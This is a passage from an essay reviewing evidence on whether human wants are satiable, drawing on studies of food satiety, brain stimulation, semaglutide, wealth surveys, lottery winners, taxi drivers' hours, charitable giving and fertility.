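In the model, the reward for very tasty food includes a bonus *T*, which the animal gets whatever its bodily state. This leads to overeating, but only up to a limit. Suppose that, in the example above, each bite adds one unit of energy and carries a bonus of 20. An animal that judges one bite at a time will eat past its set point, but each further bite raises its drive by more than the last. When it is 10 units over, the next bite would raise its drive by 21, which is more than the bonus, so it stops.

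### Enough of one food

Energy intake is only one of the things that end a meal. Another is satiety for the particular food being eaten. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes how Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist then at Oxford, discovered this while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus. The neuron had stopped responding to a sweet food that the monkey had eaten its fill of, but it responded strongly when Rolls took a peanut out of his pocket.

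In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981) looked for the same effect in people. Thirty-two students tasted eight foods and rated each from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each then ate one of the foods for lunch until they felt satisfied. Two minutes later, ratings had fallen by an average of 0.97 points for the food they had eaten and 0.27 for the other seven. After 20 minutes the falls were 0.83 and 0.26. The exception was roast beef, which stayed pleasant even to the students who had just eaten it, though only four people ate each food.

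In a second experiment, 24 students ate a first course of sausages or cheese on crackers and then received an unexpected second course. Those who got the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules on average, while those who got the other food ate 2,937, about twice as much. The more a student's liking for a food had dropped, the less of it they tended to eat in the second course.

A single set point for energy cannot explain these results, because the two foods contain similar amounts of energy. Barbara Rolls, who led the experiments, considers the effect mainly a response to taste and other sensory qualities, as she explains in an interview with Hetherington (2020), *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety*. She says it appears even with foods that contain little or no energy, and is strongest about two minutes after eating, before much digestion has occurred.

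Similar changes can last for months. Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*, tested 48 Ethiopian refugees in a settlement in Sudan. Those who had lived on the camp's millet pancakes, beans and milk for about six months rated these foods 0.28 on the same scale, and three comparable foods from the local market 1.31. Refugees who had arrived two days earlier rated both sets about 1.3. Long-term residents often traded their rations for smaller amounts of less nutritious food to vary their diet.

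These findings complicate the argument that an agent with only satiable wants will be content. Each food loses its appeal in turn, but switching foods keeps people eating. *Sensory specific satiety*, a paper on whether the effect is simple habituation, cites an experiment in which people ate 60% more in a four-course meal than in a single-course one. The four-course meal still ended, but someone whose every particular want is satiable could go on wanting indefinitely if new things to want kept appearing, and wants other than food may have no overall limit comparable to a full stomach.

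### Working for food that has lost its value

Outcome devaluation tests whether fullness changes what an animal will work for, since an animal may stop eating simply because it has no room for more. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* includes a typical version. Mice first learn to press a lever for a particular kind of pellet. They then get an hour of unlimited access either to those pellets or to their ordinary food, followed by five minutes with the lever, which now delivers nothing. Because no pellets arrive, the mice cannot discover during the test that they no longer enjoy them. If they press less after filling up on the pellets than after filling up on ordinary food, they must have been pressing to get the pellets, but if they press equally in both cases, the pressing is a habit.

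*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports this kind of test on 13 rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar solution or grain pellets. After one training session, they pressed less when they were full of the food they had been earning. Within six sessions, being full of that food no longer reduced their pressing. This change was unusually fast, probably because each trial began with the lever sliding into the cage, which may have come to trigger pressing by itself.

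Long training does not always make animals insensitive to fullness. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* studied rats for which a lever signalled food that came whether or not they pressed it. The researchers expected extended training to make the rats that initially approached the food cup insensitive to fullness, but those rats stayed sensitive. Drugs and diet can also matter. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports that cocaine made rats' behaviour more habitual, and *Junk Food Exposure Disrupts Selection of Food-Seeking Actions in Rats* found that a junk-food diet impaired rats' choice between two levers after they had filled up on one of two foods.

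When a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, its behaviour is evidence against maximisation, even though it looks insatiable. A maximiser would stop working for something that had become worthless. Habit could explain endless effort in rats or in rich people, so researchers should rule it out before inferring an endless want.

### Brain stimulation, wanting and addiction

The best evidence for a want without any limit comes from experiments on electrical stimulation of rats' brains. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that in the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received stimulation deep in its brain. Olds and Peter Milner then built a device that let the rat trigger the stimulation itself, which it did energetically and persistently. They published the result in 1954. Later experimenters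 found that rats worked especially vigorously for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the brain's reward circuitry. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats will choose this stimulation over food and water.

More recent experiments use light to activate dopamine neurons more selectively than an electrode can. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, eight mice had two levers, one of which lit a small lamp. They pressed little during the first two sessions. From the third session, the same lever also activated their dopamine neurons for about half a second, and pressing rose until it levelled off around the fifth session. The plateau is poor evidence of satiation, because there is a limit to how fast mice can press and each press blocked further stimulation for a second.

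One interpretation of these results is that an animal maximises a signal in its brain. Food normally limits the signal, so the animal looks satiable until an experimenter offers a way around the limit. The evolutionary argument about contraception and sweeteners has the same structure.

Alternatively, the electrode may bypass a control system. If someone puts a thermostat's sensor in a refrigerator, the heating will keep running even when the house is unbearably hot, but that doesn't show the thermostat was designed to produce unlimited heat. In Keramati and Gutkin's equation, stimulation would supply the bonus *T* with every press but add nothing to the body's stores, so the penalty for another press would never rise as it does for another bite of food.

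The rat would keep pressing under either reading, so its pressing is not evidence for one over the other. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes a more informative result, the "priming effect", in which rats work much harder for stimulation when they have just received some. A recent meal, by contrast, weakens hunger. A maximiser with a fixed goal would have as much reason to start again after a break as to continue. The electrode seems to create an urge that stimulation itself strengthens, which is some evidence for the bypass.

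Anyone who thinks rats are maximisers also has to say what they maximise, and pleasure is a doubtful candidate. From the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguished "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine in the relevant brain areas would no longer feed themselves, but they still showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment when given a sweet taste. Extra dopamine can make animals work harder for sugar even though they show no more enjoyment of it.

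Newer work in mice fits this picture but refines it. In *Hedonic eating is controlled by dopamine neurons that oppose GLP-1R satiety*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave mice a sweet liquid food, either at full strength or heavily diluted. The mice licked the tastier version for longer in each bout but did not start more often. Activating dopamine neurons during licking also lengthened bouts, but activating them at other times did not. In this experiment, dopamine delayed stopping without making the mice seek food. In *Ventral pallidal GABAergic neurons control hedonic feeding and obesity*, destroying a different group of neurons reduced overeating in mice but spared their control of eating for need. Eating for pleasure therefore seems to depend partly on different neurons from eating for need.

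Addiction is the human condition that most resembles the behaviour of the rat at the lever. Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so that people crave a drug more even if they enjoy it less. *Heroin and its metabolites* mentions a possible contributor to addiction. In rats, morphine makes brain stimulation more effective, and this effect did not weaken over several weeks of rising doses.

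Many drug users take more over time, a pattern that the body's control systems can produce without open-ended pursuit. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but over eight days they learned to counteract the drop in advance. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. If the body similarly resists a drug's other effects, a user may need larger doses just to get the same effect as before.

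People with addictions also differ from the rats in that many of them ask for help to stop. A person who seeks treatment wants something other than the next dose, and may want it more on reflection, so it would be a mistake to treat the craving as their real goal and everything else as a limit on it. The possibility of bypassing satiety still matters for enhanced humans, because someone able to redesign their own brain could remove their satiety by accident or for pleasure. Unlike the rats, they could also foresee the result and decline.

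### Drugs that strengthen satiety

The gut releases the hormone GLP-1 after meals, and the brain also makes it. Semaglutide and similar drugs, prescribed for diabetes and obesity, act on GLP-1 receptors and reduce appetite. Some patients taking these drugs have also reported losing interest in alcohol, which is surprising because the body has no need for alcohol that the drugs could satisfy.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults who were not seeking treatment. After about two months, those on semaglutide drank less than the placebo group in a laboratory session with their favourite drink, though only 25 people supplied complete data for this comparison. In daily life, they drank on about as many days as the placebo group, but they had fewer drinks on the days they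 drank and reported less craving.

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, which involved 108 people with obesity who wanted treatment. All were offered therapy sessions, and half received semaglutide at doses that rose over 26 weeks. At the start, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. By the end, this had fallen to roughly 5 days with semaglutide and 9 with the placebo. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo. A blood marker of drinking fell only in the semaglutide group, so the difference was not only in what people reported.

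Other results are more mixed. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial that missed its main target. The drug did not eliminate craving in the laboratory, and participants drank about as often as before but had fewer days of heavy drinking. Among the 13 smokers in Hendershot's trial, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on the placebo, but Klausen and colleagues found no clear effect among 31 smokers. In a survey reported in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026), nearly half of those who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they cut back within three months. The drug may not account for all of that reduction, since Klausen's placebo group improved a lot without it.

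The mechanisms that restrain hunger may also restrain craving for alcohol, and the drug may strengthen them. The trials give this some support, since the drug reduced how much people drank on an occasion more clearly than how often they drank. But people may also have drunk less because they felt sick, without any change in the brain's response to reward. In Klausen's trial, 57% of the semaglutide group had nausea, against 7% of the placebo group, and 24% developed an aversion to food, against 2%. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial from 2026, treats the contributions of reward, weight loss and aversion as an open question.

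In mice, the body's regulation of weight seems to counteract semaglutide. Zhu and colleagues found that the drug at first shortened the animals' bouts of eating tasty food and weakened the response of their dopamine neurons. As the mice lost weight, both returned to their earlier levels, even though the dose was rising. When the experimenters inhibited the dopamine neurons, the mice ate less again. If the body has a set point for weight, one would expect appetite to recover as weight falls further below it. People may differ in the details, but Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which patients on these drugs had fewer cravings while sweet food tasted about as good to them as before, much as Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking would suggest.

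### Wants that have no bodily set point

Set points make sense for temperature and blood sugar because too much is as dangerous as too little. Having too many admirers carries no similar danger. If appetites evolved limits where excess was harmful, there may have been little selection pressure for a limit on the desire for status, and the experiments on food do not show whether one evolved.

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, money becomes rewarding because it predicts food, warmth and other things that reduce drive. If that were the only source of its value, a person who was certain of meeting every future need would have no further use for it. But people also want money for status, for their children and for causes they care about. A theorist could give each of these wants its own set point, but would then need a way to measure that set point other than waiting to see when the person stops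 pursuing the want. Physiologists can measure a rat's temperature without watching what it does, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for ambition.

Love seems harder to test for satiation than hunger. A parent may have had enough of a toddler's company by bedtime, so company may satiate much as food does, but the parent still cares just as much about the child's safety. Hunger is a desire for a change in one's own body, whereas concern for a child is a desire about someone else, and there is no obvious way to run a devaluation test by sating a parent with a child's safety.

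Moral aims are often of this second kind. A campaign against malaria can go no further once there are no cases left, but that limit comes from the disease rather than the campaigner's bodily state. One campaigner might then retire, while another might start on tuberculosis. Finding out which is more common requires looking at what people do with money, status and opportunities to help once their own needs are met.

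## Money, status and helping others: whether people ever have enough

Many introductory economics textbooks teach that human wants have no limit. The psychologist Paul Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, found that these books offer either no evidence for this or only anecdotes, such as a car buyer who soon wants a better car. An economics professor who edits a journal told him that very few economists believe the claim literally. Economics does not depend on the claim, because resources are scarce whenever people want more than is currently available, even if a finite amount would satisfy each person.

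### The money people want for an ideal life

In 2022 Bain and Renata Bongiorno published a survey that asked nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they would want in it. The researchers worried that people would think of the long hours, risks or crimes it might take to get rich, so they offered a choice of eight imaginary lotteries with the same odds (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes rose tenfold at a time from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

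Bain and Bongiorno reasoned that anyone with unlimited wants would choose the largest prize, $100 billion. In every country, only a minority did. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* that 32% of Americans and 8% of people in China chose it in the first of two studies, while the share in the second ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia. Most people in 86% of the countries thought $10 million or less would be enough, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022). The most popular prizes were $1 million and $10 million. Hardly anyone chose $1 billion, but more people chose $100 billion. Those who wanted more than a comfortable fortune apparently saw little reason to choose less than the maximum.

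The answers are harder to interpret than they look because the prizes were free. Someone with no use for more than $10 million would lose nothing by taking $100 billion and giving the rest away, so having enough is not by itself a reason to refuse the larger prize. Those who refused it may have thought that vast wealth would be a burden or that it is wrong for one person to have so much, or they may have been estimating what an ideal life costs. The survey is fairly good evidence about the lives people want, but weaker evidence about what they would do if someone offered them more.

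Ten million dollars is also far more than most people will ever own, so someone who would be satisfied with that amount would behave much like someone who always wants more throughout an ordinary working life.

Economists who disliked the result pointed Bain to work by Richard Easterlin, who used a large American survey that ran for 16 years. Respondents said which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, they kept wanting about two more goods than they owned. If he is right, each want can be satisfied but the standard for "enough" keeps moving, as Herbert Simon thought it could.

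Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same survey using all 11,865 respondents, where Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. In answer to broader questions, only about half wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. But the survey listed only ten goods, so someone who owned all ten could not report wanting another. Bain replies that nobody raised this objection to Easterlin's work. That is a fair complaint about Bain's reviewers, but the limit biases the results towards contentment, so it weakens Bain's conclusion more than Easterlin's. Comparing richer with poorer people also cannot show how one person's wants change as that person gets richer.

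### Happiness, health and length of life

Money is only a means to most of what people want, so it helps to ask directly how much they want of those other things. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested what they call the maximisation principle, the assumption that people would choose the highest possible level of any good thing if there were no practical limits. Their first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and territories, and the second had about 6,000 in 27 countries. Participants rated their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum). They also chose an ideal IQ and lifespan.

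The typical ideal was about 70 to 80, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. Many more people wanted maximum health than maximum happiness. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which roughly one person in 45 reaches. On average, people wanted to live to 90. When they were asked to imagine a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median ideal was only 120.

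The ratings out of 100 are hard to interpret because nobody knows what 100% happiness would be like. A person who answers 75 may think that anything higher would be a kind of mania, or that a good life includes some sadness. Years and IQ points have clearer meanings, so answers in those units are stronger evidence against the maximisation principle. Even so, a person who asks for 120 years today may want another year if they are still young and healthy at 120. The same may happen each year after that, so they could live indefinitely without ever having wanted an endless life.

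A larger survey about happiness suggests the same thing. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) used answers from about 13,000 people in 49 countries. Almost all thought it ideal to be at least a little satisfied with life, but only about 15% chose the highest possible level. Around a quarter were below the maximum and did not wish to be any happier. However, the questionnaire asked how an ideal person would answer, so the results may reflect what people admire more than what they want for themselves.

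At least when one compares countries, wanting the most money and wanting the most happiness seem to be different things, not signs of a single taste for the maximum. Krys and colleagues found that people's ideal level of satisfaction is higher in countries that are rich, democratic and individualistic. In the lottery survey, the largest prize was most popular in countries where group life matters more and people accept more inequality.

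### What lottery winners do

Imaginary lotteries don't show what people do with real money. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used official records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. People who buy more tickets win more, and they may differ from other people in other ways, so the researchers compared players who had the same chance of each prize, such as contestants who drew a scratch card from the same stack on a television show. Within each group, the amount a player won depended only on luck.

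Winners' yearly earnings before tax fell slightly, by about 1.1% of the prize, and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor, or about $140,000, was nearly six times the median Swede's yearly disposable income at the time. It reduced yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. Most of the reduction came from shorter hours, and winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

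This does not fit a person who wants only money and never has enough, because such a person would have no reason to work less. It also does not show that winners had enough, since most kept working nearly as much as before. Their prizes were also far smaller than the fortunes in Bain and Bongiorno's survey. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that the effect per krona changes with the size of the prize. If earnings kept falling in proportion to the prize, a prize of about 18 million kronor ($2.5 million) would bring an average winner's earnings to zero. This rough extrapolation falls between the two sums that people most often chose for an ideal life, so people's stated ideals may be close to how they behave.

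A lottery winner who keeps working may not be after more money. Jobs also provide company, a routine and a sense of being useful, which prize money doesn't directly buy.

### Taxi drivers who stop for the day

New York taxi drivers who lease a cab for a shift keep their fares and can go home when they like. In 1997 the economist Colin Camerer and three colleagues found that drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour. They proposed that drivers set an earnings target for the day and stop when they reach it.

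Stopping work each day on reaching a fixed income target is a poor way to earn money. Suppose a driver stops at $200 a day and makes $20 an hour on Monday and $25 on Tuesday. The driver works ten hours on Monday and eight on Tuesday, and earns $400. Working eight hours on Monday and ten on Tuesday would bring in $410 for the same 18 hours.

Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, states the theory as a formula. If *Y* is the day's income, *T* the target and *h* the hours worked, the driver's utility is

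U = (1 + α)(*Y* − *T*) − θ*h*^(1+ν)/(1 + ν) below the target

U = (1 − α)(*Y* − *T*) − θ*h*^(1+ν)/(1 + ν) at or above it

Here α measures how much more a dollar matters below the target than above it, while θ and ν describe how tiring the work is. With α = 0.5, θ = 3, ν = 1 and a target of $200, the driver stops at exactly $200 whenever pay is between $20 and about $35 an hour. But at $60 an hour, the same driver works ten hours and earns $600. Money beyond the target is less attractive to the driver, but it still has value. So even if Camerer and his colleagues were right about the drivers, they had not found people who wanted only a fixed amount of money.

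Farber tested the theory on every trip that a random sample of 8,802 drivers made between 2009 and 2013. Most drivers worked longer when pay was better. New drivers who didn't were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to respond more to pay. He also tested the popular idea that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their targets early. There were about 7% fewer cabs in rainy hours, but drivers earned no more per hour, since slower traffic cancelled out the extra demand. Those who went home probably did so because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

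Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, point out that Farber's published results still showed about a third of day-shift drivers working less when pay rose. Using all the trips from 2013, they found that recent earnings affected a driver's decision to stop much more than the day's total did. For a driver who had worked eight and a half hours, a 10% increase in the day's earnings raised the chance of stopping by 10% if the money came in the last hour, and hardly at all if it came in the first four. They infer that a driver's standard for the day's earnings rises after unexpected earnings, by about 40% of the surprise within an hour and 90% within four.

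Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, offer a simpler explanation. A long trip from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx pays well but leaves the driver where there are few passengers, so the next hour will probably pay badly and it is sensible to stop. Their model of drivers who look ahead and have no target reproduces both the original finding and the one about recent earnings, so it is hard to treat any of the New York results as evidence of satiation.

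Targets seem more real among the 257 Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers studied in Dupas and Robinson's *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*. Many aimed to earn the cash they needed that day. Dupas and Robinson suggest that people doing such tiring work are tempted to quit early, and use the goal to keep themselves going. If so, the target makes them work more than they otherwise would, and is weak evidence of how much money they would like to have.

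### What each doubling adds

Research on well-being provides some of the best evidence that money never stops mattering. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, and found no such plateau. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the data together. They concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) that happiness keeps rising with income for most people, and levels off at around $100,000 only among the least happy fifth. In 2024 Killingsworth found that very wealthy people were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people on high incomes.

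In these studies, well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Going from $25,000 to $50,000 a year brings the same improvement as going from $500,000 to $1 million, although the second step takes twenty times as much money. An extra $10,000 adds about 90 times as much well-being for someone who earns $50,000 as for someone who earns $5 million, but the gain never reaches zero.

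A rising line on such a graph does not establish that people's desire for money is insatiable. The line compares different people, and happier people may find it easier to earn more. Scores on a scale with a highest answer also cannot keep rising with the logarithm of income forever. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* describes communities with very little money that are about as satisfied as the richest countries, so money is not the only route to a high score. Even if more money always made people happier, the surveys of ideals suggest that they might not want to be as happy as possible.

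Working hours are one test of whether people value money logarithmically when they have to give something up for it. A worker with no other income who weighs the logarithm of their pay against the effort of each hour would work the same hours at $10 an hour as at $1,000. Doubling the wage doubles what an hour earns, but it also halves the value of each dollar, because the worker now has twice as many, and the two effects cancel.

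In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would work about 15 hours a week. Hours have not fallen that far, but they do fall as countries get richer. Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos, in *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (2018), found that adults in poor countries work about 50% more hours than adults in rich ones. In most countries, better-paid workers also work fewer hours than worse-paid ones, but in the richest countries hours stay level or even rise with pay.

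Falling working hours suggest that money loses its value faster than the logarithm implies. If each doubling of income added half as much value as the one before, all the doublings together would add less than twice what the first did, and the desire for money would be bounded. But taxes, pensions and labour laws also reduce hours in rich countries, and the pattern among their best-paid workers fits the logarithm at least as well as it fits a faster decline. The evidence shows that extra money matters less as people get richer, but it doesn't show whether the value of money has a ceiling.

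### Status and the very rich

Some people may want money mainly for the position it gives them. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, in *Is More Always Better?* (1998), asked people to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others.

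A want like this has a limit in one sense, since nobody can rank higher than first, but the resources needed to stay first depend on what everyone else does. Suppose two neighbours each want the bigger house, and they take turns building one 10% bigger than the other's. After eight turns the latest house is more than twice the size of the original, though neither neighbour cared about size for its own sake. Competition for status, like an arms race, can therefore use up resources without limit even if the want behind it is bounded. Making everyone more intelligent would not end the contest, because each competitor's rivals would improve too.

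But people can leave such contests or choose smaller ones. A person of modest income may be the best gardener in the street and care little about who has the biggest house. It is hard to know how many people do this, because those who leave a contest attract less attention than those who stay.

The same problem affects conclusions about billionaires. Many of them keep accumulating wealth long after they could buy anything they might use, but this does not show that people in general would do the same if nothing restrained them, because a list of the richest people leaves out those who stopped earlier. Someone who sold a company for $10 million and took up sailing will never appear on it. Fortunes can also grow with no effort from their owners, and a founder may hold on to shares to keep control of a company. Some very rich people do stop. Chuck Feeney, who made billions from duty-free shops,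 gave away more than $8 billion and kept about $2 million. Billionaires do show that some people's pursuit of wealth has no obvious end, and that a few such people can end up with a large share of all wealth.

### Helping others

The desire for a better world is one of the wants that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to be satisfied very late, if ever. The lottery survey gives this some support, because people who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would spend it on social problems. But most of them still planned to spend it on themselves, and their answers about values showed no greater concern for other people.

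By contrast, the amount people say they would pay to help can stay almost the same as the number helped rises. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their household would pay for nets to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. At the first group's price of four cents a bird, the third group would have offered $8,000.

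A limited budget does not explain why people gave the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 20,000, though few households could spare $8,000 for birds. Perhaps people pictured a single bird covered in oil and named a sum that matched how they felt. The number of birds would then not really have affected their answer, and they might regard this as a mistake once someone pointed it out. Or perhaps they wanted to do something for wildlife, and $80 felt like a decent contribution. In that case, they would have wanted to have helped, which a single donation can satisfy.

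These explanations make different predictions about reflection. Anyone who saw the proposals side by side would presumably agree that saving 200,000 birds is better than saving 2,000. But even someone who thinks it is a hundred times better need not pay a hundred times as much for it, because they have other uses for the money.

People can also correct an inconsistency in their giving by caring less. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people a chance to donate real money to a charity that fights hunger in Africa. People gave about twice as much after reading about one seven-year-old girl as after reading statistics about millions of people. When the researchers explained this tendency beforehand, people gave less to the girl and no more to the millions, which narrowed the gap. A brief lesson falls far short of full reflection, but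 the result counts against assuming that people who notice the inconsistency will resolve it in favour of the larger number.

Some people who want to do the most good still limit how much they give. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least 10% of their income to charities that they think do the most good. A member who gives exactly 10%, and looks for the charity that will save the most lives with it, maximises the good that the money does but not the amount given. They would always judge a world with fewer deaths to be better, however few there already were, but they are willing to sacrifice only so much to bring it about.

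Greater power could make a large difference for someone like this. A person who could prevent a million deaths without giving anything up would probably do it, then do it again, and their limit on sacrifice would never stop them. Whether they would ever finish depends on what they think helping is for. Someone who wants to relieve suffering would be done when nobody is suffering, while someone who wants to add as much happiness as possible could always add another happy person. People who give the same $80 today may disagree about this and never have had a reason to find out.

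## Reproduction: whether people pursue what natural selection favoured

People stop wanting food when they are full, and most can name a sum of money that would be enough for them. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, so the number of children people want is a more direct test of whether they pursue what it favoured. Someone who did would never have enough descendants, and would keep having children as long as each one increased the number of descendants they could expect in the long run.

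### Birth rates and population

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The population is still growing, although the average number of births per woman fell from around five in the 1960s to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). More than two thirds of people now live in places where the figure is below 2.1. A rate of about 2.1 is the replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the last if few people die young.

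The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it likely that global fertility fell below replacement in 2026, according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They estimate at most 2.19 births per woman, against a global replacement level of about 2.20, which is above 2.1 because more children die in poor countries (Qazinform, *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*). The United Nations figure for the same year is 2.23, and they accept that measurement error could account for so small a gap. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the United Nations had projected, which is some reason to prefer the lower estimate. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population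 to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations (2024) expected a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Annual birth rates can mislead, because they dip when women postpone having children and recover when the postponed births arrive. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) therefore look at how many children women have over their lifetimes. Wherever that number has fallen low, it has not risen again. More women have no children, and those who become mothers have fewer. Government incentives can raise births in a particular year without much changing the lifetime total.

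The fall in fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits the pattern, and suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They add that a small change in people's choices can move the average a lot, because people have children in whole numbers. If half of all women have one child fewer, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3, and each generation goes from about 14% smaller than the last to about 38% smaller. So a population can start to shrink quickly even though most people want children nearly as much as their parents did.

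### How many children people want

The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) surveyed more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries for *Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026). Two children was the most common ideal in five of the seven regions. According to UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026), people in the two regions of sub-Saharan Africa more often wanted larger families, and men wanted more children than women did. The most widely shared reason for having children, considered important by about 80%, was that children make their parents happy. All the respondents were internet users, and the results do not represent whole countries, but the preference for small families is probably too widespread to be explained by this bias.

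Many people do not get the family they want. The United Nations reports that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they would like, and that more of them end up childless than intended to. In high-fertility countries, unintended pregnancies remain common, and in some countries many women who want to avoid pregnancy are not using modern contraception. Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?* reports that in an earlier UNFPA survey of 14 countries, 37% of adults expected to have their ideal number of children, 11% expected fewer, 7% expected more, and 45% did not know or would not say. In the same survey, 39% said money had limited or would limit the size of their family.

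The people who gave these answers care about having children but don't want as many as possible. If everyone had their ideal family, the average would be somewhere around two or three children, when many women could have ten. The desire for children looks satiable in most people, even if the desire for those children to do well is not.

When people name an ideal number of children, they may already be allowing for what they would have to give up. In the section on decision theory, an agent with an endless want for books stopped at nine because each book took effort to get. Similarly, parents who would never have to lose sleep, money or a career might want five children instead of two. But family size has fallen while most countries have become richer and safer, so a shortage of resources cannot be the whole reason for small families. A shortage of time is harder to rule out, since a parent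 who earns more also gives up more by staying at home.

### What someone trying to spread their genes would do

Soares argued in 2022 that people regularly trade reproduction against other things they value. His most extreme example is an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that would spread your genes as effectively as those atoms allowed. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would consider this close to the best offer imaginable. Almost everyone else would find it abhorrent, including devoted parents, because they love their children rather than their children's genomes.

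Nobody will ever face that choice, but men can donate sperm. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *A lot of people want kids*, point out that sperm banks pay their donors, when men who wanted to spread their genes ought to be paying the banks. Gwern, in *Ethical sperm donation*, cites a report that the average donor at Cryos, a Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25 children. Another donor learned that he had 70, and appears to have had more than 200 by 2013. That would be over a hundred times as many as a father of two has, and donors don't have to help raise the children.

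The number of donors is an imperfect measure of how many men would like to donate. Banks turn down most applicants, some countries limit how many families can use one donor, and some men may dislike the thought of having children they will never meet. None of this explains why so few men apply. The dislike of having children they will never meet also supports Soares, since a man who refuses to donate because he could not look after the children cares about something other than how many there are. Egg donation is weaker evidence about motives, because it requires hormone injections and a medical procedure.

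Soares grants that if a small change to human psychology would have greatly increased people's fitness, selection would probably have made it already. This is plausible for the conditions in which people evolved, but sperm banks are too recent for selection to have made men eager to donate to them.

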